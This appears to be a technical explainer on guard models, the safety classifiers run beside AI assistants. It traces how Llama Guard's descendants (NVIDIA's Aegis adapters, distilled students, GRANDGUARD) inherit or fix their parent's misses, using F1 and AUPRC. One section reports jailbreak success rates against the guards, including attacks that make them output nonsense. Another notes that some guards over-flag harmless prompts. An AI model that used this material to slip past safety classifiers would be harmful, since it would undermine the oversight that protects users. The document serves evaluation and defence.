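# Guard models fine-tuned from or labeled by earlier guard models

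## Guard models and the ways one can descend from another

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt to an AI assistant, or the assistant's reply, as safe or unsafe. Developers run one alongside the assistant to block dangerous requests before the assistant answers them, or harmful answers before the user sees them. Most recent guard models are themselves large language models, retrained to output a short label instead of holding a conversation. Making one from scratch takes thousands of labeled examples, many of them unpleasant to read, so developers often start from an existing guard model. They may continue training its weights, train a new model on its labels, or use it to sort their training data. The older model is called the parent guard and the newer one its descendant, which may inherit the parent's errors.

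NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes a guard model that Meta released in April 2025. In its example, the user asks "how do I make a bomb?" and the model outputs "unsafe" on one line and "S9" on the next. S9 is the code for indiscriminate weapons in a list of fourteen harm categories. For a harmless prompt, the model outputs only "safe".

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that each input to the guard contains the list of categories, the conversation and instructions on output format, and that developers can rewrite the list for their own purposes. Whether a verdict is correct therefore depends on the policy. If the list has no entry for election misinformation, "safe" is the correct verdict on a false polling date, but a tester with a broader policy will count it as a miss (harmful content that a guard labels safe).

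### The first Llama Guard

Meta published the original Llama Guard in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose language model, which means they continued its training on a smaller, specialized dataset. They collected 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, used three quarters for training, and kept the rest for evaluation. The prompts came from harmlessness data collected by the AI company Anthropic. Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks the company's own models, then labeled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned a category.

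Prompts and responses need separate labels because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the reply breaks a rule, and it falls under the criminal planning category. The other five categories are violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm.

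The data are spread very unevenly across these six categories. Criminal planning has 3,915 prompts, guns and illegal weapons 166, and suicide and self-harm 89, of which about 67 would have been in the training split. The model's ability to recognize self-harm presumably comes mostly from Llama 2's earlier training on general text. Inan and colleagues disclaim perfect coverage of their policy, and all of their fine-tuning data are in English.

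Meta released Llama Guard's weights and invited researchers to fine-tune them further. In the Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real exchanges with toxicity labels. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to perform about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. It had this advantage even though ToxicChat defines harm differently from Meta. The result concerns average performance and doesn't show whether Llama Guard's particular blind spots also persisted after fine-tuning.

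### What the later versions started from

Each numbered version of Llama Guard starts from a new general-purpose Llama model, not from the previous guard's weights. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 from Llama 3 8B, according to the model card reproduced in QuantFactory's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on that model family, describes Llama Guard 3 as a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, specifies the pretrained Llama 3.1 version. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that also reads images and started from Llama 3.2 11B Vision. For Llama Guard 4, Meta removed most of the parameters from the pretrained Llama 4 Scout and then trained the smaller model for safety classification.

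Later Llama Guard models reuse training data from earlier ones. For Llama Guard 2, Meta obtained new labels for the first guard's training set under eleven categories. For Llama Guard 3, it reused the first guard's English data, added other languages and tool use, and had Llama 3 label some of the new responses. Chi and colleagues reused text from the Llama Guard 3 training set. For Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA reports "a blend of data from" the two Llama Guard 3 models, which most likely means their training data, since the same page gives the labeling method as human. So the labels in this line come from people and general-purpose language models, and nothing in the documents indicates that a full-size Llama Guard was trained on an earlier guard's classifications.

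In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe a 440-megabyte guard that runs on a phone. They took the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, removed layers and neurons, stored the weights at lower precision, and trained the result to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, Llama Guard 3-8B. This technique, called distillation, raised F1, an accuracy measure defined below, by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The paper names Llama Guard 2-8B as the teacher in its introduction and Llama Guard 3-8B in its method, but both are earlier guards.

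Similarities between related guard models are hard to interpret because the models may share both data and base-model ancestry. Llama Guard 2 misses 27.7% of self-harm content on Meta's internal test but only 4.2% of violent crimes. Scarce early data cannot fully explain this difference. The original dataset had only 89 self-harm prompts, but the first taxonomy had no privacy category, and Llama Guard 2 misses just 5.7% of privacy violations. Miss rates by category also cannot separate the effect of scarce early data from weaknesses of the base model or the difficulty of the topic.

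### Scores, thresholds and misses

A guard's verdict is based on a numerical score. The first word Llama Guard generates is "safe" or "unsafe", and Meta uses the probability that it is "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. Any item that scores at or above a chosen threshold counts as unsafe. The table shows ten invented items, with verdicts at two thresholds.

| Item | True label | Score | Verdict at 0.5 | Verdict at 0.25 |
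|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.97 | unsafe | unsafe |
| B | harmful | 0.91 | unsafe | unsafe |
| C | harmful | 0.78 | unsafe | unsafe |
| D | harmless | 0.62 | unsafe | unsafe |
| E | harmful | 0.45 | safe | unsafe |
| F | harmless | 0.38 | safe | unsafe |
| G | harmful | 0.30 | safe | unsafe |
| H | harmless | 0.12 | safe | safe |
| I | harmless | 0.06 | safe | safe |
| J | harmless | 0.02 | safe | safe |

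Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags three of five, so recall is 0.60, and E and G are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here one of five, or 0.20. (A real false positive might be a question about how to kill a process in Linux, which Llama Guard 2 correctly labels safe in its model card.) Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, three of four, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

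F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Lowering the same guard's threshold to 0.25 adds E and G to the flagged items, but also F. Recall rises to 1.00 and F1 to 0.83, while the false-positive rate doubles to 0.40 and precision falls to 5/7.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures only how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision so far at each harmful item, and average those values. For A, B, C, E and G, the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7, which average 0.90. The calculation uses no threshold, so halving all ten scores would leave AUPRC at 0.90, even though a guard with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing and its F1 would drop to zero. Random scores on a large test set yield an AUPRC close to the proportion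 of harmful items in it.

A descendant can beat its parent on F1 just because its scores are distributed differently around the 0.5 threshold. On Meta's eleven-category test for Llama Guard 2, the first Llama Guard has an F1 of only 0.665 at that threshold, but an AUPRC of 0.854 and a false-positive rate of 0.027. Unless harmful items are rare in the test, these figures imply a recall of roughly one half. Meta attributes the weak result to the five extra categories, which surely explain part of it, but the AUPRC suggests that a lower threshold would have caught some of the harmful items the model missed. AUPRC can't be used in every comparison, because some systems return a verdict without a probability. Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure content filter.

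All of these measures need a gold set, meaning test items whose labels do not come from the guard under test or its relatives. Otherwise a descendant can be scored as correct when it repeats its parent's mistakes. The measures also don't identify which items a guard gets wrong. A second guard with a recall of 0.60 on the table above might also miss E and G, giving two joint misses (harmful items that both guards label safe), or it might miss A and B, giving none. If the two guards' misses were statistically independent, the expected rate of joint misses would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16% of harmful items.

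Guards with similar average scores can differ widely on individual benchmarks. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested many guards on five public benchmarks of assistant replies. Llama Guard 2 averaged an F1 of 67.1% and Llama Guard 3 averaged 66.8%, but Llama Guard 3 scored 6.7 points higher than Llama Guard 2 on HarmBench and 6.5 points lower on SafeRLHF.

### Four routes of descent

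A developer can copy the parent's weights and continue training, either on all of them or on an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the originals frozen. NVIDIA's first Aegis guards are adapters on Llama Guard. The new model can keep its parent's weakness on a topic if the new data contain nothing to correct it. But when the new data are plentiful, they may affect the model's behavior more than its parent does. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and its F1 on the BeaverTails test rose from 0.736 to 0.852, with a false-positive rate of 0.101. MD-Judge, which other developers had also trained on BeaverTails, had an F1 of 0.849 and a false-positive rate of 0.098. At least in these aggregate scores, the fine-tuned model resembled MD-Judge more than its own parent.

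A guard model trained on an earlier guard's labels learns from that guard's answers but doesn't inherit its weights. The usual motive is to get a model that needs less compute to run. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 as a teacher because guards of one to nine billion parameters take seconds per item on an ordinary processor. Some student models, such as HarmAug, learn from a mixture of Llama Guard verdicts and other labels, so they may learn to classify correctly some items that Llama Guard gets wrong.

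An earlier guard can also influence a later one less directly, by filtering its training data. Choi and colleagues drew part of the training data for their guard, ExpGuard, from two large collections of real chats, and used labels from OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted safety classifier, to balance harmful and benign prompts. Three language models from different developers then assigned the final labels, so a wrong label from the API did not automatically become a wrong training label. The pipeline also discards items whose final label contradicts their intended type. If that check applies to the chat prompts, it would delete the harmful prompts that the API had labeled benign. The API misses many harmful prompts, with an F1 of 9.6% on HarmBench prompts. ExpGuard still reached 99.2% on the same prompts, probably because most of its training data came from elsewhere.

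The weakest connection between two guards occurs when the developers of one choose annotators for their agreement with the other. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) could not use the guard model WildGuard directly for licensing reasons, so they assembled a jury of three language models whose labels correlated well with WildGuard's. The dataset contains no WildGuard labels, but this selection favors a jury that labels content as WildGuard would, possibly including its mistakes.

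| Route | Example | What can pass to the descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Llama Guard fine-tuned on ToxicChat (Inan and colleagues) | Any tendency in the parent's weights that new training leaves in place, even on topics absent from the new data |
| Teacher labels | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, distilled from a larger Llama Guard (Fedorov and colleagues) | The parent's errors on the items it labels, and its degree of confidence if the student learns from probabilities |
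| Filtered data | ExpGuard, with chat prompts sampled by Moderation API labels (Choi and colleagues) | Gaps and imbalances in the training set |
| Annotators chosen for agreement | Aegis 2.0, with a jury matched to WildGuard (Ghosh and colleagues) | A lean toward the parent's side on disputed items |

The table lists what can pass from a parent guard to its descendants, but a parent's errors may not all pass. New data may overwrite a mistake, or a student may fail to learn it. An inherited mistake may also affect different items in different descendants, so a second guard could still catch what the first one misses. Which errors do pass from parent to descendant, and do they make the descendants fail on the same items?

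## Aegis: adapters trained on top of Llama Guard

In 2024 NVIDIA built two guard models, Llama Guard Defensive and Llama Guard Permissive, by training adapters on top of Meta's first Llama Guard. They are a good test of inheritance through weights because NVIDIA published the recipe and several other groups later ran all three models on the same benchmarks. Both NVIDIA models catch many more harmful prompts than Llama Guard does. Most of that gain seems to come from labeling more prompts "unsafe" overall, and less of it from ranking prompts more accurately by how harmful they are.

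### How an adapter changes its parent

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, or weight matrices. Inside the model a piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, the vector x, and each matrix W turns its input x into an output Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves W frozen and places two much smaller matrices, A and B, beside it:

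output = Wx + BAx

Many of the matrices in Llama Guard have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. With an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so it reduces x to 16 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and it expands those 16 numbers into a correction of 4,096 numbers, which the model scales by a fixed factor and adds to Wx. W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 131,072, less than 1% as many.

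At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so the correction is zero and the new guard gives exactly the same verdicts as Llama Guard. After each small batch of labeled examples, the training program adjusts A and B to make the correct labels slightly more probable. W never changes, so removing the adapter restores the original Llama Guard.

It is harder to say how much of the parent's behavior the adapter preserves. At any one matrix, the part of x that A maps to zero produces the same output as before. With rank 16, this holds for at least 4,080 of the 4,096 independent directions in which x can vary. That fraction, 99.6%, doesn't predict how many of the parent's verdicts stay the same, because real inputs mix many directions and a correction in one layer changes what the next layer receives. Each verdict also depends on a single number, the difference between the model's scores for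 "safe" and "unsafe", and even a small adapter can raise that number for every input. Within the form of change that LoRA allows, the training data determines which verdicts change.

### NVIDIA's data and recipe

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) took its training prompts from the Anthropic harmlessness data that Meta had also used for Llama Guard, and used Mistral, a general-purpose language model, to write the responses. Twelve annotators labeled the conversations, with at least three annotations per conversation and about 74% agreement. They labeled each conversation as a whole, so an unsafe label doesn't show whether the problem was in the prompt or the response. The collection had grown to 26,541 examples by the time of the paper, and 11,000 of them were used to train the adapters.

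This labeling did not use Llama Guard's verdicts, so the models fine-tuned from it could have inherited its errors only through the weights. Errors they share with it could also come from the common pool of prompts.

The annotators chose from thirteen risk categories, compared with Meta's six. Ghosh and colleagues separated hate from violence, and sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, and they added privacy, harassment, threats and profanity. The annotators could also mark an item "Needs Caution" when they could not tell from the context whether it was harmful, as in the guidelines' example, "Off-course you want to hurt me!" About 13% of the labels in the full collection are "Needs Caution".

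Ghosh and colleagues counted these ambiguous items as unsafe when training Defensive and as safe when training Permissive. The rest of the recipe is the same for both guards, with adapters of rank 16, three passes through the data, a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.000001. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is low. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) used a rate a hundred times higher for an adapter on Llama Guard 3, but they trained for only 200 steps. NVIDIA's recipe comes to about 8,250 steps if the batch size of 4 refers to the whole machine, so the low rate alone does not prove that the adapters stayed close to the parent model.

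NVIDIA distributes Defensive as an adapter, according to the tags on its download page, *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0*. NVIDIA also used it in the guardrail for its Cosmos 1.0 models, together with a keyword blocklist and filters for generated video. The Aegis line soon stopped using Llama Guard's weights. *GuardReasoner* (2025) lists Aegis Guard 2.0 as trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025) started from the same model.

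### Scores of the parent and the descendants

Ghosh and colleagues tested the guards on a held-out part of their own data and on three datasets from other developers: the OpenAI Moderation dataset, ToxicChat, and SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous prompts. They also trained an adapter on NeMo43B, a general-purpose NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters that is unrelated to Llama Guard, again counting ambiguous items as unsafe. They wanted several guards because the paper also proposes a method for switching between them during use. The paper reports no AUPRC for the NeMo models because the testers had no access to their probabilities.

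| Test | Measure | Llama Guard | Permissive | Defensive | NeMo43B | NeMo43B-Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | AUPRC | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.844 | – | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | F1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ToxicChat | AUPRC | 0.664 | 0.703 | 0.699 | – | – |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Aegis test set | AUPRC | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.941 | – | – |
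| Aegis test set | F1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Share flagged | 87% | 98% | 100% | 93% | 97% |

On NVIDIA's own test set, F1 rises from 0.62 for the original Llama Guard to 0.85 for Defensive and 0.76 for Permissive, while AUPRC barely changes. On OpenAI Moderation, the three models' AUPRC scores are within 0.003 of each other, but Defensive's F1 is 0.08 lower than the original's. AUPRC improves noticeably only on ToxicChat.

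Lee and colleagues later ran their own tests of Llama Guard and an Aegis guard on four benchmarks, comparing both with their own small student model. They list only one Aegis guard, and its scores don't clearly match either variant.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard F1 | Aegis F1 | Llama Guard AUPRC | Aegis AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.752 | 0.698 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| ToxicChat | 0.582 | 0.669 | 0.700 | 0.746 |
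| HarmBench | 0.501 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.818 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.479 | 0.669 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| Average | 0.579 | 0.704 | 0.768 | 0.789 |

The average F1 rises by 0.125 and the average AUPRC by 0.021. The F1 gain is larger even after accounting for AUPRC's higher starting point. The Aegis guard closes about 30% of the parent model's gap to a perfect F1, but only 9% of its gap to a perfect AUPRC.

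### Signs of a moved threshold

When F1 rises sharply but AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stays the same, the simplest explanation is that training raised most items' scores without changing their order much, so more of them passed 0.5. Lowering the parent's threshold would have had the same effect, as in the ten-item example given earlier.

This separates two kinds of miss that a descendant can inherit. Some harmful items score just under 0.5 in the parent but above nearly all harmless ones. A descendant that gives generally higher scores will catch these. Other harmful items rank below most harmless ones, and a descendant that keeps the ranking will keep missing them unless it also flags most harmless items.

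Llama Guard misses harmful prompts far more often than it flags harmless ones, so it can gain a lot of recall by giving up some precision. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran it on 359 prompts from the Aegis test data and found that it missed 39.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3.2% of the harmless ones. On the WildGuardMix prompts, it missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones.

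Changing the threshold, without any training, could have raised Llama Guard's F1 on NVIDIA's test set from 0.62 to 0.79. The set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) reports, based on information from one of the Aegis researchers, that NVIDIA counts the ambiguous items as unsafe in evaluation. That makes 787 of the 1,199 items harmful, or 66%. With a threshold of zero, Llama Guard would flag every item, which would give it a precision of 0.66, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.79. Given its AUPRC of 0.930, some higher threshold would very likely have done better. Counting ambiguous items as unsafe also limits Permissive's recall to 0.81 if it labels all of them safe, as its training data taught it to.

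Liu and colleagues also gave each guard a prompt that consisted of a single space. Llama Guard put the probability of "unsafe" at 24.5%, Permissive at 46.9% and Defensive at 70.6%. There is nothing in a blank prompt to judge, so these numbers show which way each guard leans by default. The differences are easier to compare as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of "unsafe":

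- Llama Guard: −1.13
- Permissive: −0.12
- Defensive: +0.88

Permissive's log-odds are 1.0 above Llama Guard's, and Defensive's are 2.0 above. The shifts were smaller when the whole prompt was the word "unsafe", at only 0.1 for Permissive and 0.75 for Defensive. If the larger shifts applied to all inputs, Permissive at a threshold of 0.5 would give the same verdicts as Llama Guard at 0.27, and Defensive at 0.5 the same verdicts as Llama Guard at 0.12. An uneven shift can still preserve the ranking of inputs, but two inputs are too few to show whether this one does in general.

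Liu and colleagues provide a broader test in an experiment meant to improve calibration, the match between a guard's confidence and how often it is right. They measured the average mismatch on seven sets of prompts. One of their corrections divides a guard's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" by the probabilities it gives for a blank prompt, which is mathematically equivalent to moving the threshold to the blank prompt's score. If Defensive and Permissive differ mainly in their thresholds, the correction should bring their calibration errors close together, and it reduces the average difference from 8.3 percentage points to 1.4. The average gap between Defensive and Llama Guard also shrinks, from 15.4 points to 4.9. On the Aegis prompts both have an error of 22.0% after the correction, but a gap of more than 8 points remains on WildGuardMix and SimpleSafetyTests. Defensive and Permissive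 are therefore probably close to the same guard with different thresholds, while both differ from Llama Guard by more than a threshold shift. Calibration error is an average over many items, so even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the scores agree item by item.

Bassani and Sanchez (2024), in *GuardBench*, compared all three guards on 40 datasets, 19 of which contain only harmful prompts. On all 19, Defensive has the highest recall, and Llama Guard never has higher recall than Permissive. Lowering the threshold for flagging prompts from Llama Guard to Permissive to Defensive would produce this order, but it would also produce more false alarms. Results on XSTest, which mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, suggest more false alarms. F1 falls from 0.819 for Llama Guard to 0.783 for Defensive, which Bassani and Sanchez take as a sign of exaggerated caution.

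Some of the largest gains are on subjects that the training data barely covered. Llama Guard caught 12.8% of 977 requests for help with cyberattacks, Permissive 50.5% and Defensive 81.3%. NVIDIA's taxonomy has no main category for malware and files it under "Other", a label with 132 examples in the full collection. The data are in English, yet Defensive reached an F1 of 0.819 on prompts translated into German, where Llama Guard scored 0.718. In SimpleSafetyTests, Llama Guard missed up to a quarter of the prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, while the descendants missed almost none. Yet the adapters saw only about 80 examples on suicide and self-harm, if the 11,000 training examples had the same mix as the whole collection. The adapters may have learned a general idea of harm from other subjects and applied it to these. But the 31-point difference in recall between Permissive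 and Defensive on cyberattacks comes only from relabeling the ambiguous items, which is hard to explain as new knowledge about malware.

### Policies, harmful shares and missing comparisons

In these tests, Ghosh and colleagues gave Llama Guard Meta's six categories but used their own longer policy for its descendants. That policy forbids, for instance, swear words aimed at no one and even discussing the arguments for and against gun ownership. One entry covers anything "that cannot be considered 'safe' with the information provided". The longer policy could raise scores without any training, and it may account for part of the shift on blank prompts. The paper prints one instruction for both of its Llama Guard variants, so this doubt applies less to the difference between Permissive and Defensive.

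The mismatch also makes Llama Guard look worse than it is. After Zheng and colleagues cleaned the Aegis test data and removed ambiguous items, 636 harmful items remained, and about a quarter of them were labeled as privacy, harassment or profanity. Meta's six categories cover none of these. Counting the ambiguous items as well, up to 39% of what NVIDIA considers harmful may be content that Llama Guard could reasonably label safe under its own policy. An F1 of 0.62 implies that Llama Guard missed a little over half of the harmful items, so most of its misses could be disagreements about policy. This is an upper limit, since Llama Guard surely flagged some of the harassment, but one still can't read the rise from 0.62 to 0.85 as a count of corrected errors.

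AUPRC also has a weakness on this test set: 66% of the items are harmful, so random scores would already yield about 0.66, which leaves a narrow range above that. Perspective API, a Google service for detecting toxic comments, has an AUPRC of 0.860 there but an F1 of 0.24. Even quite different rankings would score near the top, so the move from 0.930 to 0.941 is poor evidence that the ranking stayed the same. Bassani and Sanchez left AUPRC out of their benchmark because, they argue, it favors precision over recall and hides important differences. Their objection is fair for anyone who has to run a guard at its default setting.

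But the inflation doesn't affect every test. Only 31% of the items in OpenAI Moderation are harmful, and the three guards' scores are closer together there than on any other test. Liu and colleagues put the harmful share at about 45% for the HarmBench responses and 17% for those in WildGuardMix. On comparable data, Lee and colleagues found that AUPRC rose by 0.011 and 0.018, while F1 rose by 0.28 and 0.19. ToxicChat is the exception in both papers. Few of its items are harmful, and AUPRC rose by 0.035 to 0.046, so the adapters evidently did reorder some items.

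More fundamentally, equal AUPRC doesn't imply equal rankings. In the ten-item example, swapping the scores of A and E, both harmful, leaves AUPRC at 0.90 because harmful items still occupy the same positions in the ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the guard now misses A and G instead of E and G. Real guards could also have similar AUPRCs but different rankings. OpenAI's Moderation API has an AUPRC of 0.856 on the OpenAI Moderation data, close to Llama Guard's 0.845, but that doesn't show that one descends from the other. To find out whether the descendants kept the parent's ranking, one would have to give them and the parent the same policy, compare their scores on each item, and check which harmful items stay near the bottom. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report such a comparison.

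### The same data on an unrelated model

NeMo43B-Defensive is a partial control because it was trained on the same human labels but without Llama Guard's weights. Before training, NeMo43B and Llama Guard differed in F1 by 0.17 on OpenAI Moderation, 0.11 on ToxicChat and 0.21 on the Aegis test set. After training, NeMo43B-Defensive and Llama Guard Defensive were within 0.04 of each other on all three. The new data affected these averages much more than the starting model did, as was also the case when Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails.

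The guards could still have converged in their thresholds and not in their judgments. Two guards trained on the same mix of labels tend to flag a similar share of items, which alone brings their F1 scores closer. AUPRC would help distinguish these explanations, but it is missing for NeMo. The comparison is also uneven because NeMo43B has six times as many parameters as Llama Guard, its adapter had rank 32 and ten passes through the data, and its prompt listed only the category names, without the policy text.

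Zheng and colleagues report the missing AUPRC for another unrelated model, a 67-million-parameter classifier built on a small version of the language model BERT and trained on about 8,600 of the Aegis examples. It reached an AUPRC of 0.946 and an F1 of 0.89 on the Aegis test data. They had removed the ambiguous items, which makes the test easier, so it would be wrong to say that their model beats Defensive. But since a model with no link to Llama Guard reached 0.946, we can't infer anything about the two descendants' ancestry from their AUPRC of 0.941.

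On GuardBench, Llama Guard, Defensive and Permissive all have their lowest recall on the same five of the 19 datasets with only harmful prompts: the cyberattack requests, DoNotAnswer, HarmfulQA, HarmBench and the Do Anything Now questions. So does MD-Judge, a guard that other developers built from Mistral 7B. MD-Judge has none of Llama Guard's weights, though part of its training data goes back to the same Anthropic prompts. It is therefore likelier that these datasets are hard for guards of this generation, or that their labels are stricter than most policies, than that the adapters inherited the weaknesses from Llama Guard. Strict labels may well explain the low recall on DoNotAnswer, where even Defensive flags only half of the prompts.

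Ancestry may show more clearly in the results on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. Ghosh and colleagues attacked the guards with prompts from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting an attack until it works. They counted an attack as successful if the guard's output contained neither "unsafe" nor "Needs Caution" nor the name of a risk category. The attacks succeeded against Llama Guard 67% of the time and against its descendant 33%. Training on the same labels cut the rate from 89% to zero for NeMo43B, which is unrelated to Llama Guard. Many of the successful attacks made the guard repeat a word endlessly or produce nonsense rather than judge the content safe, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. The frozen weights may be why the weakness survived in Llama Guard's descendant, but NeMo's greater size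 and longer training could explain the difference equally well. The sample was also probably tiny. The paper mentions 30 such prompts, but it gives the 89% rate as 88.88%, which is not a possible share of 30, and all the reported rates are ninths.

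## Repairing a known gap by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3

NVIDIA trained its Aegis adapters on harmful content in general, but other groups have since fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to fix specific weaknesses. In one case, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful prompts the guard caught from 36% to 96%. It also reduced false alarms, which lowering the guard's threshold could not have done. But the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, and the developers published no separate score for the ordinary harms the guard is also supposed to catch.

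### Requests that are dangerous for older users

In *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are harmless from most people but risky from an older person. One example is asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. Another is asking about the highest tower nearby and adding, "I am so old and life feels meaningless."

They drew up a list of 50 risk types from 25 reports of AI-related harm to older adults, 1,000 posts in an online forum on eldercare, and six earlier studies. The list covers mental well-being, money, medicine, abuse and manipulation, and privacy. Whatever the user's intentions, they label a prompt unsafe if the user is recognizably old, the request matches one of the risk types, and the prompt mentions no safety precautions.

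Three researchers wrote 500 such prompts, ten for each risk type. A language model used them as examples to generate 10,000 candidates, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 filtered these down to 3,249 unsafe prompts. For each one, a language model then wrote a safe version that keeps most of the wording but removes the risk, and the researchers checked the result. The benchmark also has 3,906 chatbot responses, again half of them safe. To check the labels, Fan and colleagues asked 60 crowd workers to judge a sample of 100 prompts, considering harm to an older adult in particular. The majority verdicts agreed well with the benchmark (Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but this agreement supports the labels only under that definition of harm.

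Fan and colleagues then trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Llama Guard 3. They used 2,000 items from the new benchmark, half of them safe. To preserve what the guard could already do, they added 1,242 items from three public datasets on general harms. Training took 500 steps and about two hours on one graphics card. The learning rate was twenty times the one NVIDIA used for Aegis.

The table shows the results on prompts, along with those of two OpenAI guards. Omni-moderation is the model used in OpenAI's hosted moderation service, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is an open-weight model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. The false-positive rates can be calculated from the other columns because half of the prompts are safe.

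| Guard | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 0.057 | 0.989 | 52.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.287 | 0.749 | 59.6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.356 | 0.797 | 63.3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.353 | 0.792 | 63.0% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.380 | 0.931 | 67.6% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, new risk list in its instructions | 0.518 | 0.808 | 69.7% | 12% |
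| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, new written policy | 0.860 | 0.952 | 90.9% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 0.963 | 0.961 | 96.2% | 4% |

Recall rose by 61 points while the false-positive rate fell by more than half, so the adapter must have changed how the model ranks prompts by score. Accuracy on chatbot responses also rose, from 61.5% to 93.2%.

When Fan and colleagues left the safe twins out of the training data, the guard still caught 96.5% of the unsafe prompts, but it also flagged nearly nine in ten of the safe ones. Every unsafe prompt involves an older person, so without harmless prompts on the same subjects, the adapter could reduce its training error just by associating signs of old age with the answer "unsafe".

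### How much the test shows

Fan and colleagues split their data evenly into training and evaluation sets with the same mix of sources. The prompts in both sets were developed from the same 500 examples, passed the same filter and cover the same 50 risk types. A language model rewrote prompts to produce the safe ones in both sets, so the guard may partly have learned to spot traces of rewriting, such as an added mention of a helper. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic prompts can have stylistic quirks and differ from what real users type. A harder test would have left whole risk types out of the training data, or used real messages from older people to a chatbot. The 96.2% result is good evidence that Llama Guard 3 can learn this rule, but weaker evidence that it would apply the rule well in a care home.

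The effect on general harms is also unclear. According to the paper, the fine-tuned guard keeps its general safety behavior, but there are no before-and-after scores for categories such as weapons or hate speech. The only related evidence comes from a version trained without the general data, which had an F1 of 0.957 on prompts instead of 0.962. That score doesn't isolate general harms, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made the guard worse at detecting any of them.

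### A gap that unrelated guards share

The three Llama Guards share some training data, and all miss around two thirds of the unsafe prompts. This is poor evidence that the weakness was inherited, because OpenAI's guards, which have no known link to Llama Guard, have it too. Omni-moderation misses 94% of the unsafe prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard misses 62%.

A better explanation is that none of these guards had a policy against such requests. Meta's categories don't forbid asking how to repair a light, so "safe" is the correct verdict under Meta's rules. Even GPT-5.1, which had selected the prompts under Fan and colleagues' rule, labeled only 75.8% of a sample of them unsafe when it applied its own guidelines. With a new policy and no training, gpt-oss-safeguard's recall rose from 0.380 to 0.860.

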